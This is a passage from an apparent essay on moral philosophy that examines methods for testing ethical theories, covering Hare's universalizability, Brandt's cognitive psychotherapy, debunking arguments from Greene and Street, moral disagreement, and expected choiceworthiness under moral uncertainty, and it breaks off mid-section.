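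Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried to repair the argument by suggesting that the lecturer should adopt whichever single preference, applied to all three situations, is closest to the three he started with. If he measures closeness as we ordinarily measure distance in space, the answer is the average, −1/3, so he should drive. But he could also measure it by adding up the sizes of the differences, and the two measures can give different results. With preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the first gives +1, in favour of the act, while the second gives 0, and would still give 0 if the +6 were +600. The meaning of "ought" does not determine which measure is right.

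Daniel Elstein proposed another repair, in which the lecturer treats every preference as a reason that applies in all three situations and then adds up the reasons. The total is −1, as utilitarians want. But anyone who agrees to add up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength, has already accepted most of preference utilitarianism.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a more general complaint when he reviewed Hare's book for the London Review of Books. A libertarian may sincerely hold that taxing people to support poor single mothers would be wrong even if he were such a mother. A socialist may sincerely favour taxing the rich whoever they are. Both universalize their judgements, and neither misuses the word "ought". They disagree about how much liberty and equality matter. Nagel concluded that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition" into his analysis, Sidgwick's principle that I should not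 prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good.

Values also enter at the third step. Rabinowicz observes that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make him now want to cause pain in that hypothetical case. To exclude such preferences, Hare would need to say which preferences are corrupt. He also left open which preferences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* asks whether they include people's preferences about their neighbours' sex lives or diets, even when they would never know what the neighbours did.

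### The fanatic

Hare worried about a Nazi who wants to kill all Jews and sincerely accepts that he and his family should die too if they turn out to be Jewish. This man universalizes his judgement and still does not become a utilitarian. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare conceded that such a person could exist. Carvalho de Oliveira's *Fanático moral* (2021) explains that Hare thought most fanatics were "impure", meaning that they reasoned badly, had their facts wrong or failed to imagine being their victims. A "pure" fanatic makes none of these mistakes. Hare expected pure fanatics to be too rare to do great harm by themselves, but their rarity does not show that they are wrong.

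By 1981 Hare had a stronger answer. He treated an ideal as one more preference, which counts only in proportion to its strength and to the number of people who share it. If the victims' preference for staying alive outweighs the preferences of the fanatics, the fanatic cannot prescribe the killing universally and must give up his ideal. If the fanatics' preferences are stronger, preference utilitarianism implies that the killing is right, so the fanatic is not a counterexample to it. Hare thought that nobody would have preferences that strong.

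This answer works only if an ideal deserves no more weight than the preferences behind it. Hare thought that anyone who denies this is a kind of egoist, because he puts his own ideals above other people's stronger desires. But an abolitionist surrounded by slave-owners also denies it, because she thinks slavery is wrong however much other people want it, and she would find it odd to be called an egoist. The second half of the dilemma has a similar weakness. Someone who objects to utilitarianism because it could in principle require a massacre will hardly be satisfied to hear that it probably never will require one.

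### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt dismissed moral convictions as possible fictions and proposed to begin with desires instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or pressing her. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. He then asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. He argued that, insofar as they were benevolent, they would choose a code that maximised welfare.

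The process can change what people want. Suppose a man avoids manual work because his father sneered at it. Every day he pictures what carpenters do, what they earn and how they feel about their work. His aversion may fade without anyone telling him that carpentry is valuable, much as a fear of dogs fades in someone who spends enough time with friendly ones.

But some desires that come from upbringing do not depend on a factual mistake. The woman whose parents taught her that nobody may use another person's body without consent could spend weeks vividly imagining the man's fall from the bridge and the deaths of the five workmen, and still want a moral code that forbids the push. A man whose parents taught him to count lives could do the same and still want a code that requires it. The facts do not favour either desire, though they could correct a false belief about carpenters. Caligula is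 a harder case still, because he enjoys vividly picturing his victims' suffering.

Brandt could accept that different rational people would support different codes. Each of them could then use his method to learn something about what they want, but it could not settle for all of them whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory of rights. If he said instead that only benevolent people's choices count, he would be assuming that benevolence is better than cruelty.

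A good desire can also disappear, and so fail Brandt's test. A medical student who pictures a thousand operations may lose her wish to be a surgeon out of disgust, but this does not show that the wish was a mistake.

One could try to correct for upbringing more directly. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, faces a related problem in his version of Hare's argument, because some people have learned to think too little of themselves. When he puts himself in their place, he considers what they would prescribe if they recognized their own worth. This correction seems sensible, but it requires a view about how much people are worth, and Brandt had hoped to avoid such views.

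### Simplicity and explanatory power

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. A philosopher might compare moral theories in the same way and choose the one that explains the most with the fewest principles. Act utilitarianism does well by this standard because it has a single principle, while Ross's theory does badly because it has several independent duties and no formula for weighing them.

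But moral theories rarely fit an evaluator's judgements equally well, so she has to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Suppose a theory with one principle matches eight of her ten judgements, and a theory with five principles matches all ten. Suppose also that one of them is true and that she judges each case correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Her judgements are then 16 times as likely if the five-principle theory is true, because each of the two mismatches contributes a factor of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. She should favour the simple theory only if she already thought it more than 16 times as likely as its rival. If she is right only 60% of the time, that threshold falls from 16 to 2.25. Her choice therefore depends on how far she trusts her moral judgements and how likely she thinks morality is to be simple.

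There is a good argument for giving a simple theory a higher starting probability. If a philosopher may add principles freely, he can construct a theory to fit almost any ten judgements, so a perfect fit is not very impressive. Suppose the evaluator thinks morality is equally likely to have one principle or five. If she knows of one single-principle theory and a hundred five-principle theories, and divides her confidence equally within each group, the simple theory starts out 100 times as likely as any one of its rivals, which more than outweighs the factor of 16.

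However, this argument begins with an even split between one principle and five, which Ross would not have accepted. He thought that fitting the facts mattered more than simplicity, and he counted the convictions of thoughtful people among the facts. Physicists can defend their preference for simple laws by pointing to simple laws that went on to predict new measurements. Moral philosophers have no comparable record, because they can check a theory's predictions only against more moral judgements. Nagel ended his London Review of Books review by suggesting that in ethics "theoretical simplicity is not a virtue".

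Explanatory power is no easier to measure neutrally. Sidgwick argued that utilitarianism explains common-sense morality because people look to consequences when their ordinary rules are unclear. For example, they think it permissible to lie to a sick person for her own good. Hurka replies that people consider consequences but don't judge by them alone. Most people think that if you have harmed somebody and can either compensate him or give an equal benefit to a stranger, you should compensate him. Utilitarianism in its simplest form implies that it doesn't matter which you do.

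A utilitarian may answer that the feeling of a special duty is useful, as is the horror of pushing people off bridges. Hare explained many ordinary convictions this way, including our revulsion at betraying someone who trusts us, but Nagel found this very implausible as an account of what is wrong with betrayal. An evaluator has to decide whether a theory must explain our revulsion at betrayal or why betrayal is wrong before she can say how much utilitarianism explains.

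### Whether any of them could succeed

Some faults are particular to one of the four methods. Hare's difficulty with the two students, for instance, does not arise for Brandt. But all four methods share a problem. Each contains something that almost any evaluator could accept, such as universalizability or a demand to know the facts, but this is too weak to select a theory. The method selects one only after its author adds a further claim that supporters of rival theories reject, such as that everyone's preferences count equally or that morality is probably simple.

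This is to be expected, because if utilitarianism and a theory of rights are both consistent with all of a test's premises, no valid argument from those premises can show that either is false. Sidgwick recognised part of this problem when he warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they have almost no content.

Despite this pattern, such a test could still succeed, because a theory's supporters may accept a premise that conflicts with it without noticing. In Hare's example, a man says that he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, but he also owes money himself. If he cannot accept that his own creditor should imprison him, he must withdraw the moral judgement, though he could still imprison the debtor without claiming to be right. Daskal defends a restricted argument of this kind, which limits the moral judgements people can make but does not establish utilitarianism by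 itself.

Sidgwick's axioms offer the best chance of a more ambitious result. Almost everyone accepts benevolence in its weak form, the claim that other people's good always gives us a reason to act. If no other principle is self-evident, nothing can outweigh that reason, and we should always do what produces the most good. A utilitarian can then challenge her opponents to produce a second principle that meets the four conditions. Hurka admits that this is difficult, because despite the enormous literature on trolley cases, it is still hard to say exactly what distinguishes harming someone from failing to help. He also takes seriously Sidgwick's thought that if we can see directly that a principle is true, we should be able to see precisely what it requires.

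Hurka replies that Sidgwick barely discussed the duty not to harm, which many philosophers now consider the core of deontology, and so never showed that it fails. He adds that the demand for precision may count against benevolence too. The axiom does not settle whether we should produce the greatest total of good or the highest average, and these can conflict, as in the Repugnant Conclusion.

The utilitarian might reply that benevolence is less vague than its rivals. But an evaluator may be surer that pushing the man is wrong than that a vague principle cannot be self-evident. If Sidgwick's conditions require her to ignore that judgement, she may reasonably conclude that they are too strict. She would then be using the three-line test against a rule for testing theories.

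## Whether the origins of our values discredit the test

An evaluator may be surer that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong than she is of any rule for testing theories. Some philosophers challenge such confidence with debunking arguments, which try to show that a judgement deserves no trust because of how people came to make it. Selective debunking arguments target a few judgements, such as this one, and leave the evaluator with the rest. General ones target all moral judgements. If a general argument succeeded, it would show that we would have made the same judgements whatever the moral truth was, which is the premise the no-support claim needs.

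### Brain scans and the footbridge

The best-known selective argument grew out of experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. They suspected that people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses more emotion. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who judged 60 dilemmas while a scanner tracked their brain activity.

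The team classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm, if the harm would fall on particular people, and if it did not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the man meets all three conditions, but turning the trolley fails the last. The remaining moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, counted as impersonal. The team also used dilemmas with no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

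During personal dilemmas, participants showed more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment also measured response times. In personal dilemmas, people who called the action appropriate took 6.8 seconds on average, and people who called it inappropriate took 5.0. The other dilemmas showed no reliable difference. Greene and colleagues inferred that anyone who approves of the push has to overcome an emotional reaction first. But they called their conclusion descriptive and said they had not shown any judgement to be right or wrong.

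A larger follow-up by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, supported the view that emotion and more abstract reasoning both contribute to moral judgement and sometimes compete. Greene came to think that emotion drives typically deontological judgements, such as the one against pushing, and that reasoning drives typically consequentialist ones.

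In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker identifies several problems with the data. Greene's team had pooled the answers to very different dilemmas. One asked whether a young architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building to get rid of him, and almost everyone quickly said no. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people approve of the footbridge push and ten disapprove, all taking 7 seconds, and that twenty people reject the architect's plan in 4 seconds each. Approvals then average 7 seconds and disapprovals 5, although nobody took longer because they approved. Greene's team later found no reliable difference once they removed cases like the architect's, and other researchers who reanalysed the data in 2009 concluded that it disconfirmed the prediction.

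The classification of the dilemmas was also doubtful. When five moral philosophers examined the materials, most of them saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. In the follow-up, activity in one brain area linked to emotion predicted consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. Berker still thinks the scans strongly suggest that something like Greene's account may be true. His main objection is to what Greene and Singer inferred from it.

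### Which features matter

In 2005, Singer used Greene's findings to argue that we should disregard the usual reaction to the footbridge case. He pointed out that for most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They developed quick emotional reactions to such violence, but had no opportunity to develop one to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer saw no moral difference between killing in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing in a way that became possible only recently. He would therefore discard the judgement that the push is wrong and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

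Evolution alone cannot justify treating the two judgements differently, because our tendency to care about numbers presumably has an evolutionary history too. It is also not enough to say that emotion produced one of them, since emotions may help people notice what matters morally. Berker thinks the best version of the argument is this:

1. The judgement that it is wrong to push the man responds to how personal the harm is.
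2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So the judgement responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So it deserves no weight, whereas consequentialist judgements still do.

The claim that personal harm is no worse than impersonal harm is a moral judgement, as Greene and Singer both admit, and brain scans cannot confirm it. Berker adds that anyone who accepts this claim no longer needs the scans, because if the judgement about pushing the man off the footbridge responds to something irrelevant, it is equally suspect whether it comes from emotion or from reasoning.

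The argument also depends on what "personal" means. Many people who believe in rights would agree that it makes no moral difference how close the killer stands to the victim. But closeness may not explain their judgements. Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the harm is personal by Greene's criteria. "Personal" could instead mean whatever makes people judge the footbridge case differently from the switch case. That would protect the first premise from this objection but make the second much more controversial. If Thomson is right, people are responding to the fact that pushing the man infringes his rights, which she would not consider irrelevant.

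Her supporters can use the same argument against utilitarians. They can say that people who add up lives overlook something that matters, namely that the one man is a separate person who gains nothing when the five survive. So the judgements an evaluator discards will depend on what she already thinks is morally important.

Greene replied in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) that a modest moral premise can lead to a surprising conclusion when combined with a discovery about what our judgements respond to. The experiments with Chip and Tyrone are a good example, because the participants could not have learned by reflection alone that a name had changed their answers. So psychology can supply a premise that a debunking argument needs, although here the evidence came from a questionnaire and not a brain scan.

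It is less clear what psychologists have discovered about the footbridge. In 2009 Greene and others proposed that people object to intentional harm when the agent uses "personal force", meaning force from the agent's own muscles. Few people would say on reflection that muscles matter morally. But Berker notes that in the same study, participants who did not accept that the push would certainly save the five were also more likely to condemn it. They were judging a different case from the one the researchers described, so their answers are poor evidence about the effect of personal force.

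Greene's other argument does not require a view about which features matter. Our automatic reactions come from evolution, culture and personal experience, and he says it would be a miracle if they worked well on problems for which none of these had prepared us. He concludes that we should rely more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. The advice is sensible, but it may not apply to the push, which Singer describes as one of the oldest kinds of violence. The unfamiliar part is the certainty that killing one man will save five. Conscious reasoning also requires premises, and an evaluator who reasons that she should minimise deaths must already have judged that minimising them matters more than the man's rights.

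### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's argument has a much larger target. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, addresses realism about values of every kind, not only moral ones. One can set out her argument in six steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which value judgements people make.
2. A realist must say either that this influence is related to the independent truths about value or that it is not.
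3. If it is not, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. If it is, the relation must be that our ancestors survived and reproduced better because they could recognise those truths.
5. That is a poor scientific explanation compared with its rival.
6. So realists must accept either widespread scepticism or bad science.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that people in very different cultures think they have reason to survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures who judged the opposite are easy to imagine, but they would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have helped them. Street thinks natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and that these tendencies influenced what people judge when they reflect. She does not claim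 that anyone inherits a complete moral judgement. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and our considered judgements would have been different too. She admits that the details are speculative.

For the third step, Street compares a realist who denies any relation between natural selection and moral truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. The realist may answer that people have also been steering, by reflecting on their values for thousands of years. Street replies that reflection means assessing some values in the light of others, and she cites the wide acceptance of reflective equilibrium as evidence that we have no other way to do it. If natural selection has contaminated the values we start with, it has also contaminated the ones we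 use to correct them. An evaluator who rejects utilitarianism because of the footbridge case would then be using one unreliable judgement to reject a theory that rests on others.

In the fifth step, Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. According to the tracking account, parents should care for their children, and recognising this truth helped our ancestors. According to what Street calls the adaptive link account, parents who thought so looked after their children, who were then more likely to survive. The adaptive link account is simpler because it does not involve moral truth. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth would harm an animal in the way that failing to notice a predator could. And it explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, even though many of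 us now think this is mistaken.

*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues instead that Scanlon's form of realism needs no tracking relation. Scanlon's realism therefore escapes Street's original dilemma but faces a different version of it.

If Street is right, she supplies the premise missing from the case for the no-support claim, at least against realists. People would judge survival good whether or not it was, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Street avoids her own dilemma because, as a constructivist, she thinks that what we have reason to do depends on our values, wherever they came from.

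### Assuming that survival is good

Some realists accept that moral truths had no influence on evolution, but deny that this makes our judgements unreliable. They look for a third factor that connects the two. David Enoch's version goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection pushed people towards judgements that promote survival.
2. Survival is generally good.
3. So natural selection pushed people towards judgements that tend to be true.

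The third factor is survival. It explains why people came to think that they should feed their children and, since survival is good, it also helps to make that judgement true. Erik Wielenberg gives a similar account of rights. He suggests that any creature with the mental capacities to think about its rights has rights because of those capacities. If so, evolution could not have produced creatures who wrongly believed that they had rights.

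Both replies rely on a moral claim to link evolution to truth. Street calls such assumptions "trivially question-begging", because evolution would have led us to believe that survival is good even if it were not. She compares two people with the same belief about American history, one who learned it from a competent teacher and one who got it from a hypnotist. If the second person finds out about the hypnotist, he cannot reassure himself by saying that the belief is true and he was lucky.

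Korman and Locke (2020) also oppose these replies in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*. They list seventeen philosophers who have advanced or defended one, including Thomson and Berker.

Bayes' theorem shows that such a reply can achieve little. Someone with no view about whether survival is good would expect people to judge it good whether or not it is, so their judgement is no evidence either way. Enoch's argument does not change this, but it does show that someone already confident that survival is good can also be confident of many related judgements, even after learning how she came to make them.

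### How much may an evaluator assume?

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova (2014) replies that if we bar every moral assumption, nobody could meet the debunker's challenge, and the debunker could not even pose it. She begins with perception, which we can check only by perceiving, as in Alston's goldfinch example. If we could keep only the beliefs we had independent reason to think true, we would therefore have to give up nearly all of them, including the theory of evolution, which rests on observation. This would be so whether or not evolution had shaped our values.

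Vavova thinks debunkers need a weaker rule, that we should give up a belief if we have good reason to think it is mistaken. To use this rule, Street has to show that natural selection led us away from the moral truth, or at least not towards it. But it is hard to see how she could show this without assuming something about what is morally true. Vavova gives the example of racism. It may have been advantageous to distrust people who looked different, and we think evolution led people astray here because we think racial discrimination is wrong. If we had to suspend all our moral beliefs, we could no longer say this, because for all we knew, morality might require exactly what evolution favoured.

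One could object that we can sometimes see that a belief is unreliable without knowing the truth about its subject. If a man learns that he chose his estimate of the number of stars by spinning a roulette wheel, he should give it up, even if he has no idea how many stars there are. Street could say that evolution is like the wheel, because there are very many possible value judgements and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if natural selection had favoured the true ones.

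But Street's appeal to coincidence works only if many of the possible judgements had a serious chance of being true. One of her examples is the judgement that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If we may treat this as less likely to be true than the judgement that pain is bad, the coincidence is much less surprising. If we may not, because that would already be a moral assumption, then Street needs a reason to treat them as equally likely. Neither side can calculate how lucky we would have to be without first deciding what morality might be like. In *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, Koon (2021) develops a new version of the argument in response to objections to the principles behind the original.

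Vavova's argument limits what people may assume. Suppose a father learns that evolution explains why he thinks he should comfort his crying baby. He answers that pain is bad for the baby, so evolution has pushed parents towards a true belief. This seems fair, because nobody has given him a particular reason to doubt that pain is bad, and it is bad according to almost every moral theory he might want to test. He also couldn't set that belief aside without setting aside most of his moral beliefs.

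A landowner's son might give an answer of the same form. Suppose he learns that his family taught him that the farm workers owe them obedience, and did so because the teaching kept the estate running. He replies that order on the estate is good, so the teaching, by preserving order, pushed him towards the truth. But he has a particular reason to suspect the teaching, since his family profited from it whether or not it was true. He also assumes that order on the estate is good, when he could have set that belief aside and tested it against his many other moral beliefs, for instance that a worker's suffering matters as much as his own.

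By this standard, a person reasons like the landowner's son if she answers Greene by insisting that the push is wrong and that her emotions must therefore track the truth. So does a utilitarian who hears that his views come from his education and answers that it taught him the correct theory. Wielenberg's assumption that people have rights may be fair against someone who doubts all of morality, but it doesn't help an evaluator choose between utilitarianism and a theory of rights.

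### Findings about ourselves as background theory

Singer thought reflective equilibrium was the wrong method because judgements like the one about the push are unreliable. Berker reports that Folke Tersman replied in 2008 that wide reflective equilibrium can take such unreliability into account. The evaluator's background theories can include a psychological theory of how she makes her judgements. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a version of the method that accepts that philosophers cannot do without intuitions and adds a way to check the influence of bias on those intuitions.

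Tersman's reply works well against selective debunking because the evaluator keeps enough other judgements to decide what to do about the suspect ones. It helps a realist much less against Street, who thinks those other judgements are suspect too.

Suppose an evaluator who condemns the push reads that people object to harm when the agent uses his own muscles. She can ask herself what she would think if the bystander stood far away and used a lever to drop the man onto the track through a trapdoor. If she finds this just as wrong, muscles do not explain her judgement, and she has no reason yet to give it up. If she finds the lever acceptable, her two judgements conflict with her belief that muscles do not matter morally. She has to change her mind about the push or about the lever, and she cannot learn which from the psychological finding.

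## Choosing between frameworks when evaluators disagree or are unsure

The two evaluators at the footbridge may still disagree about the push after checking their judgements for the influence of names, muscles and page order. Philosophers have proposed ways to proceed without first deciding who is right. The evaluators can set aside the disputed judgements, look for principles that each accepts for their own reasons, or divide their confidence between theories and weigh what each theory implies. All of these seem to rely less on one person's values than the original test does.

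### Setting disputed judgements aside

Suppose you and a friend each work out in your heads what everyone owes for dinner. You get $35 and she gets $40, and she is as good at mental arithmetic as you are. *The epistemology of moral disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2017) uses this example to explain conciliationism. An epistemic peer is someone who is as likely as you are to be right about a question. According to conciliationism, you should suspend belief if your peers are split fairly evenly, between 40/60 and 60/40, and are about as confident as you are. If nineteen of twenty friends also got $35, you could keep your answer, because the twentieth probably made a slip.

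In *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement* (2024), Tersman uses this idea to answer the objection that competent people may reach widely different equilibria. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarize his proposal, someone who disagrees with her peers about a claim cannot treat her judgement of it as considered, so she should not use it as an input. The two evaluators would both drop their judgements about the push and start from what they share, which makes them less likely to reach radically different theories. Rawls's 1951 test had a similar effect, since it excluded verdicts that competent judges disputed.

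The proposal also helps somewhat with the man who believes in a duty to kill at random. Nearly everyone rejects his judgement, so if he considers other people his peers, he cannot start from it.

Tersman admits that his filter makes it more likely that several theories will fit the evaluators' judgements equally well, because it leaves fewer judgements to fit. If the evaluators discard their judgements about the footbridge push, for example, they lose the case that was most useful for choosing between utilitarianism and Thomson's theory. This will happen often, because people tend to argue about the cases on which rival theories differ.

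Some informative judgements would survive, such as the nearly universal one that the killing in the transplant case is wrong. A utilitarian who disagrees is like the one friend who got $40. But to apply the filter, he first has to know who his peers are. Most people also condemn the push, so if he counts the general public as his peers, he should give up his judgement about it and the other evaluator may keep hers. But he might count only moral philosophers. In a survey Cosker-Rowland cites, 35% of them favoured deontology, 23% consequentialism, 12% virtue ethics and 30% some other view, which leaves no majority for anyone to defer to.

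### Who counts as a peer

You can check your friend's arithmetic against a calculator, but you can check her past moral judgements only against moral judgements of your own.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the view that you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own, but argues that this will rarely disturb people's moral beliefs. To decide whether somebody is your peer on abortion, you should set aside your reasoning about abortion and ask how reliable you expect them to be. But supporters and opponents of abortion rights typically also disagree about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and how important rights are. Each side therefore expects the other to be mistaken about abortion, and neither has to count the other as a peer.

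Cosker-Rowland replies that people who disagree in these cases still agree broadly on other moral questions. People on both sides of the abortion debate think slavery is wrong, and two friends may disagree about the moral status of animals but agree about almost everything else. This agreement gives each side a reason to trust the other's moral thinking. Tersman makes a similar reply to critics who say we can't identify moral peers.

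The two evaluators fit this description. They agree that slavery and torture are wrong and that one death is less tragic than five, so each has some reason to regard the other as a peer. But it isn't clear how far this reason extends. Cosker-Rowland also points out that someone as good as you at mental arithmetic may not be as good at physics. A utilitarian could similarly say that people who are right about slavery may be unreliable about trolley problems.

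The standard of background agreement also limits the filter, which can bring together people who already share most of their moral views but has no effect on people who share very few. The philosopher Kieran Setiya imagines a community whose members share all our non-moral beliefs and are just as intelligent, but think we should brutally kill the innocent for the pleasure of the many. He argues that we should condemn these people, not defer to them, and that conciliationism about morality must therefore be false. Cosker-Rowland answers that they are no counterexample, because we have no reason to think they are as likely as we are to be right about morality. This seems correct, but they could exclude us for the same reason.

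One could try to identify peers by how they form their beliefs instead of what they believe. Benjamin Sherman suggests that we need not treat people as peers if their beliefs, unlike ours, are dogmatic, defend the status quo and result from cognitive biases. He applies this to opponents of gender equality and same-sex marriage. Cosker-Rowland objects that many supporters of gender equality are dogmatic about it too, and that if defending the status quo were a fault, egoists could claim an advantage over everyone else. Bias is a better criterion, but someone would have to show that one side is more biased. Uhlmann and colleagues found signs of bias on both sides, though in different stories. The victim's name swayed liberals, and the nationality of civilian casualties in a war swayed conservatives.

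The lack of an independent check does not by itself justify scepticism about morality. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, whom Cosker-Rowland cites, point out that biologists and young-earth creationists disagree about both the earth's age and who the experts on it are. Some creationists think God planted the fossils to mislead us, so no fossil will convince them. If knowledge required a check that everybody accepted, we would not know that the earth is millions of years old. An evaluator may therefore use some of her moral beliefs to decide who her peers are, but she cannot then call this filter independent of her values.

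Philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, so supporters who regard its critics as peers should, by their own standard, stop believing it. *How to endorse conciliationism* proposes that researchers can endorse such a view, meaning they are committed to advocating it, without believing it. That may be enough for a seminar, but an evaluator deciding whether to discard one of her firmest convictions will probably want a reason to think the view is correct.

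*Reflective equilibrium is enough* objects to any selection of judgements in advance, but an evaluator who shares this objection can still take disagreement into account. She would keep her judgement about the push, add to her background beliefs that sensible people reject it, and become less confident in it. This would lose less information than discarding the judgement. But she would have to decide how much less confident to be, and two evaluators who decide this differently may not come any closer to agreeing.

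### The same principles for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls assumed that free people will continue to hold different comprehensive doctrines, such as utilitarianism, Kantianism and various religions. He hoped they could still reach what he called an overlapping consensus, in which each person's reflective equilibrium includes the same political principles, supported by reasons the others need not accept. A utilitarian may favour religious freedom because persecution makes people miserable, a Kantian because people are entitled to choose their own way of life, and a believer because God does not value forced faith.

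The utilitarian, the Kantian and the believer each have a moral reason to keep supporting religious freedom even if their own group comes to power. Their agreement is therefore more than a truce, in which people tolerate each other only because neither side can win, and may start persecuting as soon as one side grows strong enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an answer to the complaint that a philosopher who reaches equilibrium justifies her principles only to herself. If citizens with other starting points also accept her principles, she can justify them to those citizens in their own terms. How often this would happen is uncertain. In Richard Lohse's computer simulations, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe, a consensus became more likely when more of the doctrines implied the political principles, as Rawls had suspected.

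An overlapping consensus settles what a society's institutions should be like where the doctrines overlap, but not which doctrine is true. The two evaluators might both support a law against pushing people off bridges, one because pushing someone infringes a right and the other because people who think they have to kill someone to save five are usually mistaken. They could still disagree about whether to push the man in the invented case, where killing him really is necessary to save the five.

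Agreement among people with such different doctrines might still provide some evidence. But citizens of one country may have learned to value religious freedom from the same schools and newspapers and then found reasons for it within their own doctrines, in which case their agreement has a single source.

Values also affect who takes part. Rawls looked for a consensus among reasonable doctrines, which excludes any doctrine that requires its followers to persecute heretics. Few readers will object, but the consensus is acceptable to everyone only after we have left out some of the people who would reject it, and we need a moral view to decide whom to leave out.

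### Weighing theories by their probability

An evaluator who suspends judgement about the push still has to either push the man or stand by if she is on the bridge. Cosker-Rowland considers the principle that an act is impermissible if we are not justified in believing it permissible. For example, a police officer may not fire at a target unless she has good reason to believe that no cleaner is behind it. If the evaluator applies this principle, she may not push the man. But utilitarianism implies that standing by is wrong. If she has suspended judgement about utilitarianism too, she is not justified in believing that standing by is permissible, so the principle forbids both options even though she must take one.

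MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose that people in this position should treat moral uncertainty much as they treat uncertainty about facts. The evaluator assigns a probability to each theory and a number to each option for its choiceworthiness, which is how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to that theory. With two theories, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is:

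EC(A) = (probability of theory 1 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 1) + (probability of theory 2 × choiceworthiness of A on theory 2)

She should choose the option with the highest total. (Some people have proposed giving an artificial agent several theories at once in a similar way.)

Suppose she assigns a probability of 40% to utilitarianism and 60% to a theory of rights. The push has a value of 4 under utilitarianism, since it saves four lives on balance, and −10 under the theory of rights. Standing by has a value of 0 under both. All these figures are invented.

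| Option | Utilitarianism (40%) | Theory of rights (60%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 4 | −10 | 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4 |
| Stand by | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should stand by, and she should still do so if she thinks utilitarianism is 70% likely, because the total for pushing is then 2.8 − 3, or −0.2. She should push only if her confidence in utilitarianism is above about 71%. If she followed the theory she found most probable, she would push once her confidence in utilitarianism passed 50%. Many people find the more cautious result sensible, since the push would be a grave wrong if the theory of rights were true.

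But this result depends heavily on the figure of −10. If the evaluator replaces it with −1, she should push at any confidence above 20%. Neither theory supplies the figure, since utilitarians measure acts in well-being and a rights theorist may deny that any amount of well-being has the same value as a right. To choose a figure, the evaluator needs a common scale for theories that do not share one. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem.

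### When an improbable theory takes over

Now suppose a farmer is deciding whether to spray her field. She is 99.9% confident in a theory on which only people matter, and on this theory spraying is worth 100, because it will protect the village's food. She gives the remaining 0.1% to a theory on which each insect's death counts as −1. Spraying will kill ten million insects. Its expected choiceworthiness is:

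0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 99.9 − 10,000 = −9,900.1

So the rule forbids her to spray. It would allow her to protect the food only if she were more than 99.999% confident that insects do not matter. If she then heard of a theory on which each insect counts a thousand times as much, she would have to be much more confident still. And if a theory made killing an insect infinitely bad, any probability above zero that the theory was true would be enough to forbid spraying.

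Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, though Hare used the word in a different sense. A theory the farmer considers almost certainly false determines what she must do, solely because it assigns such large numbers.

Some defenders of the rule point out that gamblers face a similar problem with tiny chances of enormous prizes, and suggest adopting whatever solution proves best there, such as ignoring very small probabilities. Others would rescale the theories so that none can prevail merely because its numbers are bigger. Variance voting does this by adjusting each theory's figures until they are equally spread out. If we apply it to the farmer's two options alone, the stakes are the same under each theory, so the more probable theory prevails and she may spray.

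However, if the evaluator on the bridge applies the same rescaling to her two options, she should push as soon as she is 51% confident in utilitarianism. The rule would no longer account for the possibility that more is at stake according to one theory than the other, so it would lose the caution that made it attractive.

### The same test, one level up

The objection from fanaticism has a familiar form:

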